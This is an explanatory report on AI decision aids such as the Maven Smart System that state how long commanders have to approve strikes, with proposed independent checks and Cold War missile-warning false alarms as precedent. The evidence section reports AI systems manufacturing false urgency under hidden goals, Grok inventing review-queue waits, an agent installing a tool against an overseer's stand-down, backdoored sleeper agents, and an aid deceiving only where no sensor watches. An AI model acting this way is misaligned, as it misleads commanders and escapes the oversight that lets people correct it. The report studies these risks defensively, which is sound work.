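# Independent checks on an AI system's claims about how much time commanders have to decide

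## What is a decision window, and why check one that an AI has stated?

An AI decision aid is software that uses artificial intelligence to interpret information and recommend action to a military commander, who keeps the formal authority to approve or refuse. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of such software: it takes in many kinds of data, generates information for particular users, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its picture of the situation with others, and connects directly to existing military systems.

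A decision window is the time left in which a commander's approval can still have its intended effect. Commanders need to know how long it is because an action that would work now may be useless in ten minutes. If an AI system states the window along with its recommendation, the same software both proposes the action and sets the time for examining it. Careful examination may reveal that the system has picked the wrong target or made some other mistake, but a stated window that is too short can deprive the commander of the chance to look.

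### The Maven Smart System

The US government owns the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops. It grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, founded in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines drone video, satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence and documents in one map. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each. The user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration of this sequence, from an observed threat to a set of options for the commander. For artillery strikes,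 Maven sends the fire order to the unit after a human approves, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven can also list targets of one type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Officials estimate that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

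Maven's reported capacity is well above the number of actual strikes. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises the work of the journalist Katrina Manson, who puts capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 after. Manson's book reports a similar fivefold gain in speed, which CSIS traces to one anonymous official. In the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by CSIS's count, and Terrill reports more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many commanders share that load, but at that pace a habit of trusting stated deadlines would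 affect thousands of decisions.

The CSIS account of Maven's display mentions time to strike, which is one part of a decision window, but not a deadline for approval. Adding one would be a small step, though, and the tools are getting faster. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that perform tasks on a user's behalf) that will scan intelligence feeds continuously. Defense One's article about it is headlined *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

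### Working out the window

The calculation is a subtraction:

decision window = time to event − (time to transmit the order + time to carry it out)

Time to event is the time until the threatened event, such as a missile's impact or an enemy launch. Working back from an expected event to find the latest time for a decision is older than AI. Army planners do this to mark decision points on a map. If a decision takes two hours to put into effect, the commander must make it while the enemy is still at least two hours from the place where the commander plans to strike.

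In an invented case, an AI decision aid displays a warning that a coastal missile battery will fire on a friendly ship in 12 minutes, and it recommends an air strike on the battery. Transmitting the order takes 1 minute and the strike takes 5. The commander therefore has 12 − (1 + 5) = 6 minutes to approve the strike.

Because a fixed response time is subtracted from the time to event to get the window, an error in the time to event is proportionally larger in the window. Suppose the battery will really fire in 16 minutes, not the 12 the aid estimated. The estimate is a quarter too low, but the stated window of 6 minutes is 40 per cent shorter than the true window of 10. Overestimating the response time also shortens the stated window. If the 12-minute estimate is right but the aircraft can strike in 3 minutes rather than 5, the commander has 8 minutes. Checking the claim also takes time,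 so a check that takes 4 of the 6 minutes leaves 2.

### Three claims in one number

"Approve within 6 minutes" contains at least three claims, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

The 12-minute figure is a claim that the enemy battery will fire at a particular time. The evidence for it comes from sensors and intelligence reports, most of which the aid has already processed before the commander sees a result.

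The 1 minute and the 5 minutes concern the commander's own forces, so the staff can work them out without the aid. Communications logs show how long earlier orders took to arrive, and the aircraft's position and speed and the weapon's flight time give the rest. An officer with a table of past strikes could test these figures long before any alert and correct them in seconds during one. The figures also depend on which weapon the aid recommends. With a drone already overhead that could hit the battery in 2 minutes, the commander would have 9 minutes to decide. An aid can therefore shorten the window by recommending a slow option, without stating anything false about the enemy.

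A six-minute deadline also implies that approval in the seventh minute would come too late to matter. That may be true, but the ship might be able to shoot the missile down or sail out of range, and a strike after the first launch could still prevent a second. The commander has to weigh the added harm of waiting until minute seven, which depends on the ship's defences, against the harm of bombing the wrong thing, and the subtraction that produces the deadline includes neither.

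### Observed events and forecasts

How far anyone can check the claim about the enemy depends on whether the event has already begun.

If the battery has fired, radar can track the missile, a second kind of sensor can confirm or contradict the track, and the time to impact can be calculated from the missile's position and speed. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) calls for extra scrutiny of any decision aid that makes predictions, but exempts predictions based on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, such as the impact point of a ballistic missile.

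In the coastal case the battery has not fired, so the 12 minutes is a forecast of what its crew will do, based on signs such as a raised launcher or an active radar. A second sensor can confirm that the launcher is up, but no sensor can observe a launch that has not happened or an order that the crew's commander may not yet have given. Probasco and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty irreducible and compare it to a coin toss, whose result remains uncertain no matter how many earlier tosses show that the coin is fair.

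A fuller forecast would give a range and a probability. For example, there might be a four-in-five chance that the battery fires between 5 and 40 minutes from now, and some chance that it never fires. By the formula, the commander would then have between zero and 34 minutes. A designer or the software has to pick one point in the range to get "12 minutes", so the deadline depends on that choice.

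Commanders face decisions like this one. In January 2024, US forces destroyed two Houthi anti-ship missiles on the ground in Yemen, which CENTCOM (2024) described as "prepared to launch" and an imminent threat to merchant and navy ships. A sensor can show that a missile points out to sea, but whether its launch is imminent is a judgement about the people who control it.

Many cases are mixed. An armoured column on a road has a speed that a drone can measure, but its commander can halt it.

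### Where the time pressure comes from

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish two sources of time scarcity. Inherent scarcity comes from the event, as in their example of nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between a missile's launch and its impact. Induced scarcity comes from the institution, and their example is the Israeli military's alleged use of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that the number of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each one. Amoroso and colleagues interpret these reports to mean that the haste came from superiors who expected people to keep up with the machine.

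Manufactured urgency means stating a decision window as shorter than the evidence supports, and so hastening approval. It is induced scarcity that looks inherent. A commander can argue with a superior's quota but not with a missile's flight time, and a countdown on a screen has much the same authority as the flight time, even when it is based on a guess about a crew's intentions.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, adds to the effect. Amoroso and colleagues stress that people defer in this way even when warning signs, or information they could retrieve, point the other way. They draw their explanation from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic judgement and slow analysis. When time is short, people tend to rely on fast judgement, and they then treat whatever is in view as all there is to know. A countdown is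 in view, but to find the reasons to doubt it, somebody would have to open files while the time runs down.

### How a stated window comes to be wrong

An AI system can state a decision window that is too long or too short. If the window is too long, the commander may act too late and lose the ship. If it is too short, the commander is more likely to approve the proposed action. Error, enemy deception or misalignment in the AI can all produce a window that is too short.

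Error is the most ordinary of these. Defense One (2026) describes an accidental US strike on an Iranian girls' school whose building had once been part of the military base next door. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. That mistake was about what the building was, not timing, but outdated data can make a time estimate wrong in the same way. If the system used an outdated figure for how long a crew needs to fire after raising a launcher, the 12-minute estimate would be wrong in every alert about that type of battery. Good test results give only limited reassurance because, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, high average accuracy does not rule out a rare mistake in the case at hand.

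An enemy can also use these inputs to deceive the aid. An enemy who knows that the aid treats a raised launcher as a sign of attack can raise a dummy one, provoking a hurried strike that hits the decoy or the houses beside it. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that hacking and spoofing can make machine-learning systems produce errors that operators often cannot detect, and that armed forces must always expect such attacks in war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists deception among the things that skew the data an aid relies on.

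An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those of the people it serves. Suppose developers train a decision aid with a score that rises each time a commander approves its recommendation. If commanders approve more often when the aid states a short deadline, training will favour short deadlines, even though nobody asked for them and every component works as built.

The commander sees the same six-minute window in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A dummy launcher that fools one AI model will probably fool a second model that reads the same video. An aid that misreports accurate data will pass any test of its sensors.

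### The proposed safeguards

An independent check is a test of a claim by a source that does not share the data, processing or likely errors of the source that made it. Maven makes this harder in one respect, because its purpose is to fuse many feeds into a single picture: an analyst who opens the same map on another screen has seen the same data twice. Checking also uses up part of the window. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would gain nuclear decision-makers any time at all, once they have spent the minutes needed to verify its output. The ICRC nonetheless asks for aids whose output users can cross-check against another source of information, and for enough time to deliberate. Five safeguards would serve those ends:

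- A separate sensor channel looks for the same event through a different physical effect, such as infrared heat where the first sensor used radar; for missile attacks the practice goes by the name of dual phenomenology.
- A second AI model, from other developers and with other training data, estimates the window on its own, and a wide gap between the two estimates alerts the staff.
- Human analysts rebuild the estimate from the underlying reports and from their own side's records of response times.
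- A minimum deliberation period, meaning a required interval between a recommendation and the moment when anyone can approve it or carry it out, stops a short deadline from squeezing out scrutiny altogether.
- A log of every stated deadline, the evidence behind it and what the enemy then did allows auditors to find out afterwards whether the aid's windows tend to run short.

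## Is there evidence that an AI aid could misstate the time available?

AI models can produce false urgency. In experiments, some have done so without being told to, though rarely, and usually after a researcher gave them a goal to hide from the user. These experiments mostly concern money, health or politics, and none measures whether a military aid understates the time available. There appears to be no public report of a fielded command aid giving a commander a false deadline. Other research shows how ordinary faults could make an aid's estimate too short, without any intent to deceive.

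### Tests of models that steer people

The most direct evidence comes from CogManip, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) published in June 2026 by Yue, Yan and colleagues. *CogManip* defines false urgency as creating "groundless panic regarding time limits, resource scarcity, or missed opportunities" to force an irrational decision. Its scoring rule adds that the pressure deprives the user of time to reflect and cross-check. Manufactured urgency is broader, since it would include a calm display with a wrong number on it.

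The benchmark tested 13 models on 1,000 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a product or planning a career. The tested model played an assistant, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the user for four turns. The assistant's instructions contained a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, but left the choice of tactics to the model. GPT-4o also read the assistant's replies and written reasoning and scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10.

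False urgency averaged below 1 point, while excessive flattery, pretended agreement with the user's goals and feigned neutrality each averaged above 3. The judge had instructions not to give a zero lightly, so a reluctance to award points does not explain the low average. That average could still reflect faint traces in many conversations or heavy pressure in a few. When Yue and colleagues added up the scores for all the tactics, four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4, which was about as capable, scored lower. These totals do not show which models used false urgency most, because most of the points came from other tactics.

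The simulated users kept less of their independent judgement where false urgency was more common (a correlation of −0.59). But several tactics usually appeared in the same conversation, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of false urgency.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to the model, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured the same side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, while in others they gave it a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone, without mentioning manipulation.

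In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to manipulate, and 8.8 per cent did when it had only the covert goal. False urgency was one of the eight, but appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most frequent. In conversations with simulated users, the rates were 64.5 and 22.3 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent when the researchers asked the model only to help the user reach a decision. The covert goal alone therefore raised the rate about twelvefold. A decision aid whose training rewards approvals would resemble the model with a covert goal more than the one asked only to help.

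It is less clear whether such pressure changes what people do. In the investment task, 60 per cent of those who talked to the model when it had only a covert goal staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, against 52 per cent of those who read cards. The supplement task showed no reliable effect on spending. More manipulation did not consistently persuade more people, and appeals to fear were associated with less change of mind. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) found larger shifts. Participants who talked to agents with hidden incentives rated the harmful options those agents favoured 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than participants who talked to a neutral agent did.

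In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), by contrast, some of the 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. None of these studies tested officers responsible for protecting a ship, so the size of the effect on commanders is unknown.

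### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A false deadline may also affect what an aid recommends. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline. On each turn both sides announced an intention and then, without seeing the other's move, chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. Leaving out the games against themselves, the results were:

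| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale that the models could not see, where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude's median peak score stayed near 850 in both types of game.

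All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in deadline games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a random accident built into the game raised it to all-out war. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, as losing models took larger risks.

The scenarios supplied every deadline, so these results show how models respond to deadlines, not that they invent them. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular stories, such as a regime close to collapse, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. The sample is small, and developers have since replaced all three models.

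The games suggest how one error could cause another. Suppose one program estimates that the coastal battery will fire in 12 minutes and passes that figure to a language model that proposes a response. If the estimate is too short, the commander may get a more forceful proposal and less time to question it.

### How a window can shrink without any intent to deceive

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists ways advanced AI models have failed in experiments and could plausibly fail in military use. The memo covers targeting and escalation in general, but three of the failures it lists would also affect an AI system's stated deadline.

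Besides raising dummy launchers, an enemy can feed an aid false statements about time. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) describes fraudulent web pages that give AI agents invented deadlines that the agents cannot verify locally. A military equivalent would be a staged radio message ordering a battery to fire at 14:00. The aid would correctly subtract the response time from that deadline but display a false decision window.

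**Specification gaming.** Developers sometimes reward a measure that differs slightly from what they want, and the model learns to satisfy the measure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of an aid that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Launch forecasts could go wrong in a similar way. A forecast that is too late can cost a ship, so developers might penalise each minute of lateness nine times as heavily as each minute of earliness. A model then gets its lowest expected penalty by stating the time before which it sees a 1-in-10 chance of launch:

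1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1

If the model treats every moment from 5 to 40 minutes ahead as equally likely, it will output the 10th percentile, 5 + 0.1 × 35 = 8.5 minutes, while the midpoint of its forecast is 22.5 minutes. Transmitting and carrying out the order takes 6 minutes, so the commander sees a window of 2.5 minutes, whereas the midpoint would give 16.5. The caution may be sensible, but a commander who sees only the stated figure could mistake a near-worst case for a best estimate.

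An aid with an escalation bias may recommend an air strike over jamming the battery's radar. If the strike takes 6 minutes to order and carry out and the jamming takes 1, the same 12-minute forecast leaves commanders 6 minutes to decide on the strike and 11 to decide on the jamming.

AI models differ in how often they recommend force. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios in many variations. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share for three of the eight. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An aid that varied this much could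 recommend a slow strike on one run and a quick precaution on the next, with a different deadline each time.

Language models also misjudge how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks, and their estimates were four to seven times the actual time. If an aid allows 2 minutes for replanning that takes 20 seconds, the commander loses 1 minute 40 seconds of decision time.

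Other errors would overstate the time available. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models negotiating against a clock often did much better when the researchers told them at each turn how much time remained. A model that loses track of time could still display a six-minute window after two minutes have passed. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell that a deadline had passed, and the models that failed recommended action every time.

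Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) did find, in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, that language models have some awareness of passing time, which varies with their size and reasoning ability. But ordinary software with a clock can reliably subtract the current time from a deadline, so designers have little reason to leave that calculation to a language model.

### Reports from systems in use

At least one civilian chatbot has given users invented times. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents from outside the laboratory, describes how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, misled people who had suggested edits to the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. For months it told them that their suggestions were in a review queue, with ticket numbers and a wait of 48 to 72 hours, although it had no access to any such queue. These times encouraged people to wait rather than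 hurry, but they were as baseless as a false deadline would be.

An AI agent can also misread an approval. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes one that moved from analysing a problem to promoting a tool as the solution. Its user replied "continué", which could mean "keep talking" or "go ahead". The agent took this as approval and began installing the tool at once, even though a second agent with an oversight role had told it to stand down. There was no deadline in this case, but a hurried commander could give an equally ambiguous reply.

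No comparable public case involves a military deadline. The best-known allegation against Maven concerns the strike on the Iranian girls' school. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who instead blamed human analysts. They believed that the site was on a target list prepared in advance, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On that account, a short deadline from an AI system played no part in the mistake.

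The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Militaries keep much of this information secret, and a misstated deadline is hard to notice even for the people involved. If a commander approves a strike within six minutes and it destroys an enemy battery, nobody learns whether the battery would have fired in 12 minutes, in 40 or not at all.

Users may not be looking for such errors either. GZERO Media retells Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the same concern about speed at a hearing in Washington.

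### When the aid's motive matters

During an alert, a check can work without anyone knowing why the aid is wrong. If the aid gives a window of 6 minutes and a separate estimate gives 10, the commander has reason to look again before approving, whether the difference comes from a dummy launcher, a badly chosen training score or a deliberate misstatement. Proving intent would take far longer than 6 minutes, and testing the aid might not settle the question because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

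Motive affects which cases go wrong. Suppose a drone watches the battery in half of all alerts, and a check catches 90 per cent of falsely short windows when the drone is there and 20 per cent when it is not. If the errors fall evenly across alerts, the check catches 55 per cent of them. A deceptive aid could shorten the window only when no drone was watching, and the check would then catch 20 per cent. The aid's record in alerts with a drone would look excellent. An enemy who knew the drone's schedule could get the same result by raising dummy launchers when the drone was away.

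Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a related danger, the sleeper agent. This is a model that someone has tampered with so that it behaves normally in tests but harmfully under specific conditions. Such behaviour can survive standard safety measures.

In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4's honesty varied with the stakes. It did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions. Once the conflict had escalated, it went further than announced in 70 per cent of mid-level actions and 60 per cent of high-level ones, and its opponents failed to adapt. It was playing a rival leader in a game that allowed bluffing, so this is not evidence that an aid would mislead its own commander. But commanders who judged an aid by its record in minor alerts could likewise fail to adapt if it became less honest in a serious one.

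Staff can make selective deception harder by randomly choosing alerts for extra checking and not telling the aid which ones they chose. Hiding weak spots in sensor coverage is more difficult, because an aid that combines every feed has the information to work out where they are.

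## How does a separate sensor channel test a warning?

The best-documented use of a separate sensor channel is in the US missile warning system. In 1979 and 1980, officers found that reports of mass attack were false by comparing what a computer displayed with what the sensors had detected. The method works less well when a sensor is the source of the error, and it is of little use for judging an attack that has not begun.

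### Heat first, then radar

The first sign of a missile launch is heat, which US satellites detect as infrared light from the missile's exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the satellites of the time did this. A telescope swept a line of about 6,000 detectors across the Earth every 10 seconds, and each detector measured a square roughly 1 km wide. The system compared every reading with those taken 10 seconds before and after. In 10 seconds a missile would usually move into another square, while most natural sources of infrared would hardly move. The detectors used wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. This absorption dims sunlight reflected from low clouds, but it also hides a missile until it is 10 to 15 km up, which delays detection by about one minute in a flight of 25 to 30 minutes.

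Radar detects the missile next, using radio echoes from the missile itself, so it does not depend on the engine's heat. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate investigation, reports that coastal radars were expected to detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and northern radars to detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later.

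Checking a warning with a second kind of sensor is called dual phenomenology. It helps because different things fool the two kinds of sensor. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile's exhaust to an infrared detector but not to a radar. The Moon does not look like exhaust to a satellite, but its echoes can fool a radar. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up such echoes, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).

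In 1980 four command posts used these data. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, judged whether North America was under attack. Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two posts were at the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. The satellites and newer coastal radars sent their data straight to all four. NORAD also analysed the data on its own computers and sent the results to the other three, so their duty officers had two separate displays of any submarine-missile attack. The remaining radars sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts saw only the processed version.

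### Three levels of conference

An ambiguous signal led to a formal conference call between the posts. In a missile display conference, duty officers worked out what the signal was. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order steps to help forces survive. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater's counts were:

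| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences averaged about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. Each followed a real physical signal or a change in how the sensors were set up. Sensors that must not miss a launch will react to many other things, and the conferences existed to tell these apart from launches. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, records that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

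Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with a real object in the sky. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US west coast detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and produced a "high confidence" warning that a submarine had fired a missile. The predicted impact point was 150 nautical miles off Oregon. A call about the warning woke William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered escalating the alarm, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

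That warning included a predicted time of impact, which gave the officers a second way to test it. When no missile landed at that time, they had evidence that the missile did not exist. This check needs no extra sensor, but it works only for people who can wait until the predicted time before deciding.

On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. The sensors were right about the launches, but NORAD was worried about where one missile might land. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the possible locations included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Even when a missile is in flight, the first estimate of where it will land can cover a wide area, which narrows as radars track the missile for longer.

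### November 1979: a realistic attack on the screen

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Simulated attack data, meant for testing NORAD's computers, had entered the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and that they properly began alert procedures. The same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, but officers there also had direct lines from the sensors. Within 60 seconds they noticed discrepancies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. Both kinds of sensor were working normally, so the lack of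 detections was evidence against an attack.

An official judgement took longer. Brown put it at under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of nuclear forces, although Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their seats.

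Early press reports blamed an operator for loading the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The officers on duty could judge the warning without knowing its cause, because they could see that the sensors had detected nothing.

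Test data entered NORAD's live system twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, before NORAD got a separate $16 million test centre. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a radar computer that treated a simulated target as real and a wrongly set switch at a satellite station in Australia. Staff who knew about the tests quickly recognised both errors.

### June 1980: a faulty circuit

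NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In late May and early June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly changing some of the zeros to 2s. The chip was in the equipment that packaged NORAD's results for transmission, so it introduced the error after the analysis was complete.

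The first false numbers appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody acted on them. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes what happened next.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers, and its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to the other screens. Within two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines as a precaution. SAC's screen cleared, then filled again with warnings of intercontinental missiles.

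Twelve minutes after the first false number, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles as well. The duty officer there called a missile display conference and then a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling the second conference had the unwanted effect of starting preparations to launch Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

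The command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater attribute this to three observations:

- The sensors had not detected any missiles.
- The numbers on the screens did not follow the order of events in a real attack. At one point, for example, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had all landed already.
- Different command posts were receiving very different numbers.

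The first of these relied on the separate sensor channel. Brown's memo adds that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. They did not have to request the readings or remember that they existed.

The second and third observations were possible only because the error was so crude. The simulated attack of November 1979 unfolded like a real one, as its designers intended. If a false picture were consistent and reached every post unchanged, only the sensors would help.

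After 3 June, NORAD added software to catch a repeat of the fault, but the fault returned on 6 June and the software missed it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews started their engines again. This time a conference began after two minutes, NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes instead of 33.

NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It also changed the line-check messages so they no longer resembled attack warnings, and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. SAC's duty officer had previously had to alert the bomber and tanker force at any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that, under most conditions, he now had to compare data directly from the sensors with NORAD's data. Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*,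 a NORAD talking paper, writes that SAC would wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or direct sensor data arrived. Either was enough to start the engines, a step that SAC could easily reverse.

The results of a check also have to reach the person who needs them. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, former defence secretary Robert Gates recalls that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and later 2,200. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before calling the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. Whichever date is right, officers at the command posts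 had reasons to doubt the warning within minutes, while Brzezinski was still preparing for war.

Hart and Goldwater credited the staff with preventing any irrevocable step, but they noticed an air of confusion after the posts judged the data false. They asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a true one. An enemy could try to produce that effect.

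### September 1983: an error in the sensor itself

In the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors worked correctly and the error came from the equipment that handled their data. The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor, when a satellite reported one US missile launch, then another, and eventually five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that had to validate such reports.

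Forden and colleagues reconstruct the probable cause. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the long path through the air would weaken sunlight reflected from the ground. But that night the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight straight into the detectors.

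Comparing processed data with raw data, the method that worked in the United States, would not have helped Petrov, because the false flashes were in the raw data. Radar could not have helped him quickly either, because Soviet radars detected missiles only once they had risen above the horizon. Radar gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 from the satellites, so the satellites would have been the only source for about the first 15 minutes of an attack.

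Petrov took no action because he thought the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive strike, not with five missiles. He was right, but such judgements about an enemy can fail. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a US Trident missile. It was on a path that a single missile could have taken to blind the radars before a larger attack. If the United States had planned to attack that way, a small number of missiles would not have been reassuring.

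The 1995 case also shows that the lack of a detection is evidence against a launch only if the sensor covers the launch area. Russian satellites covered the US land-based missile fields and detected no missiles rising from them. They did not cover the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which Trident submarines might fire, so the lack of a report from there was not evidence that no submarine had fired.

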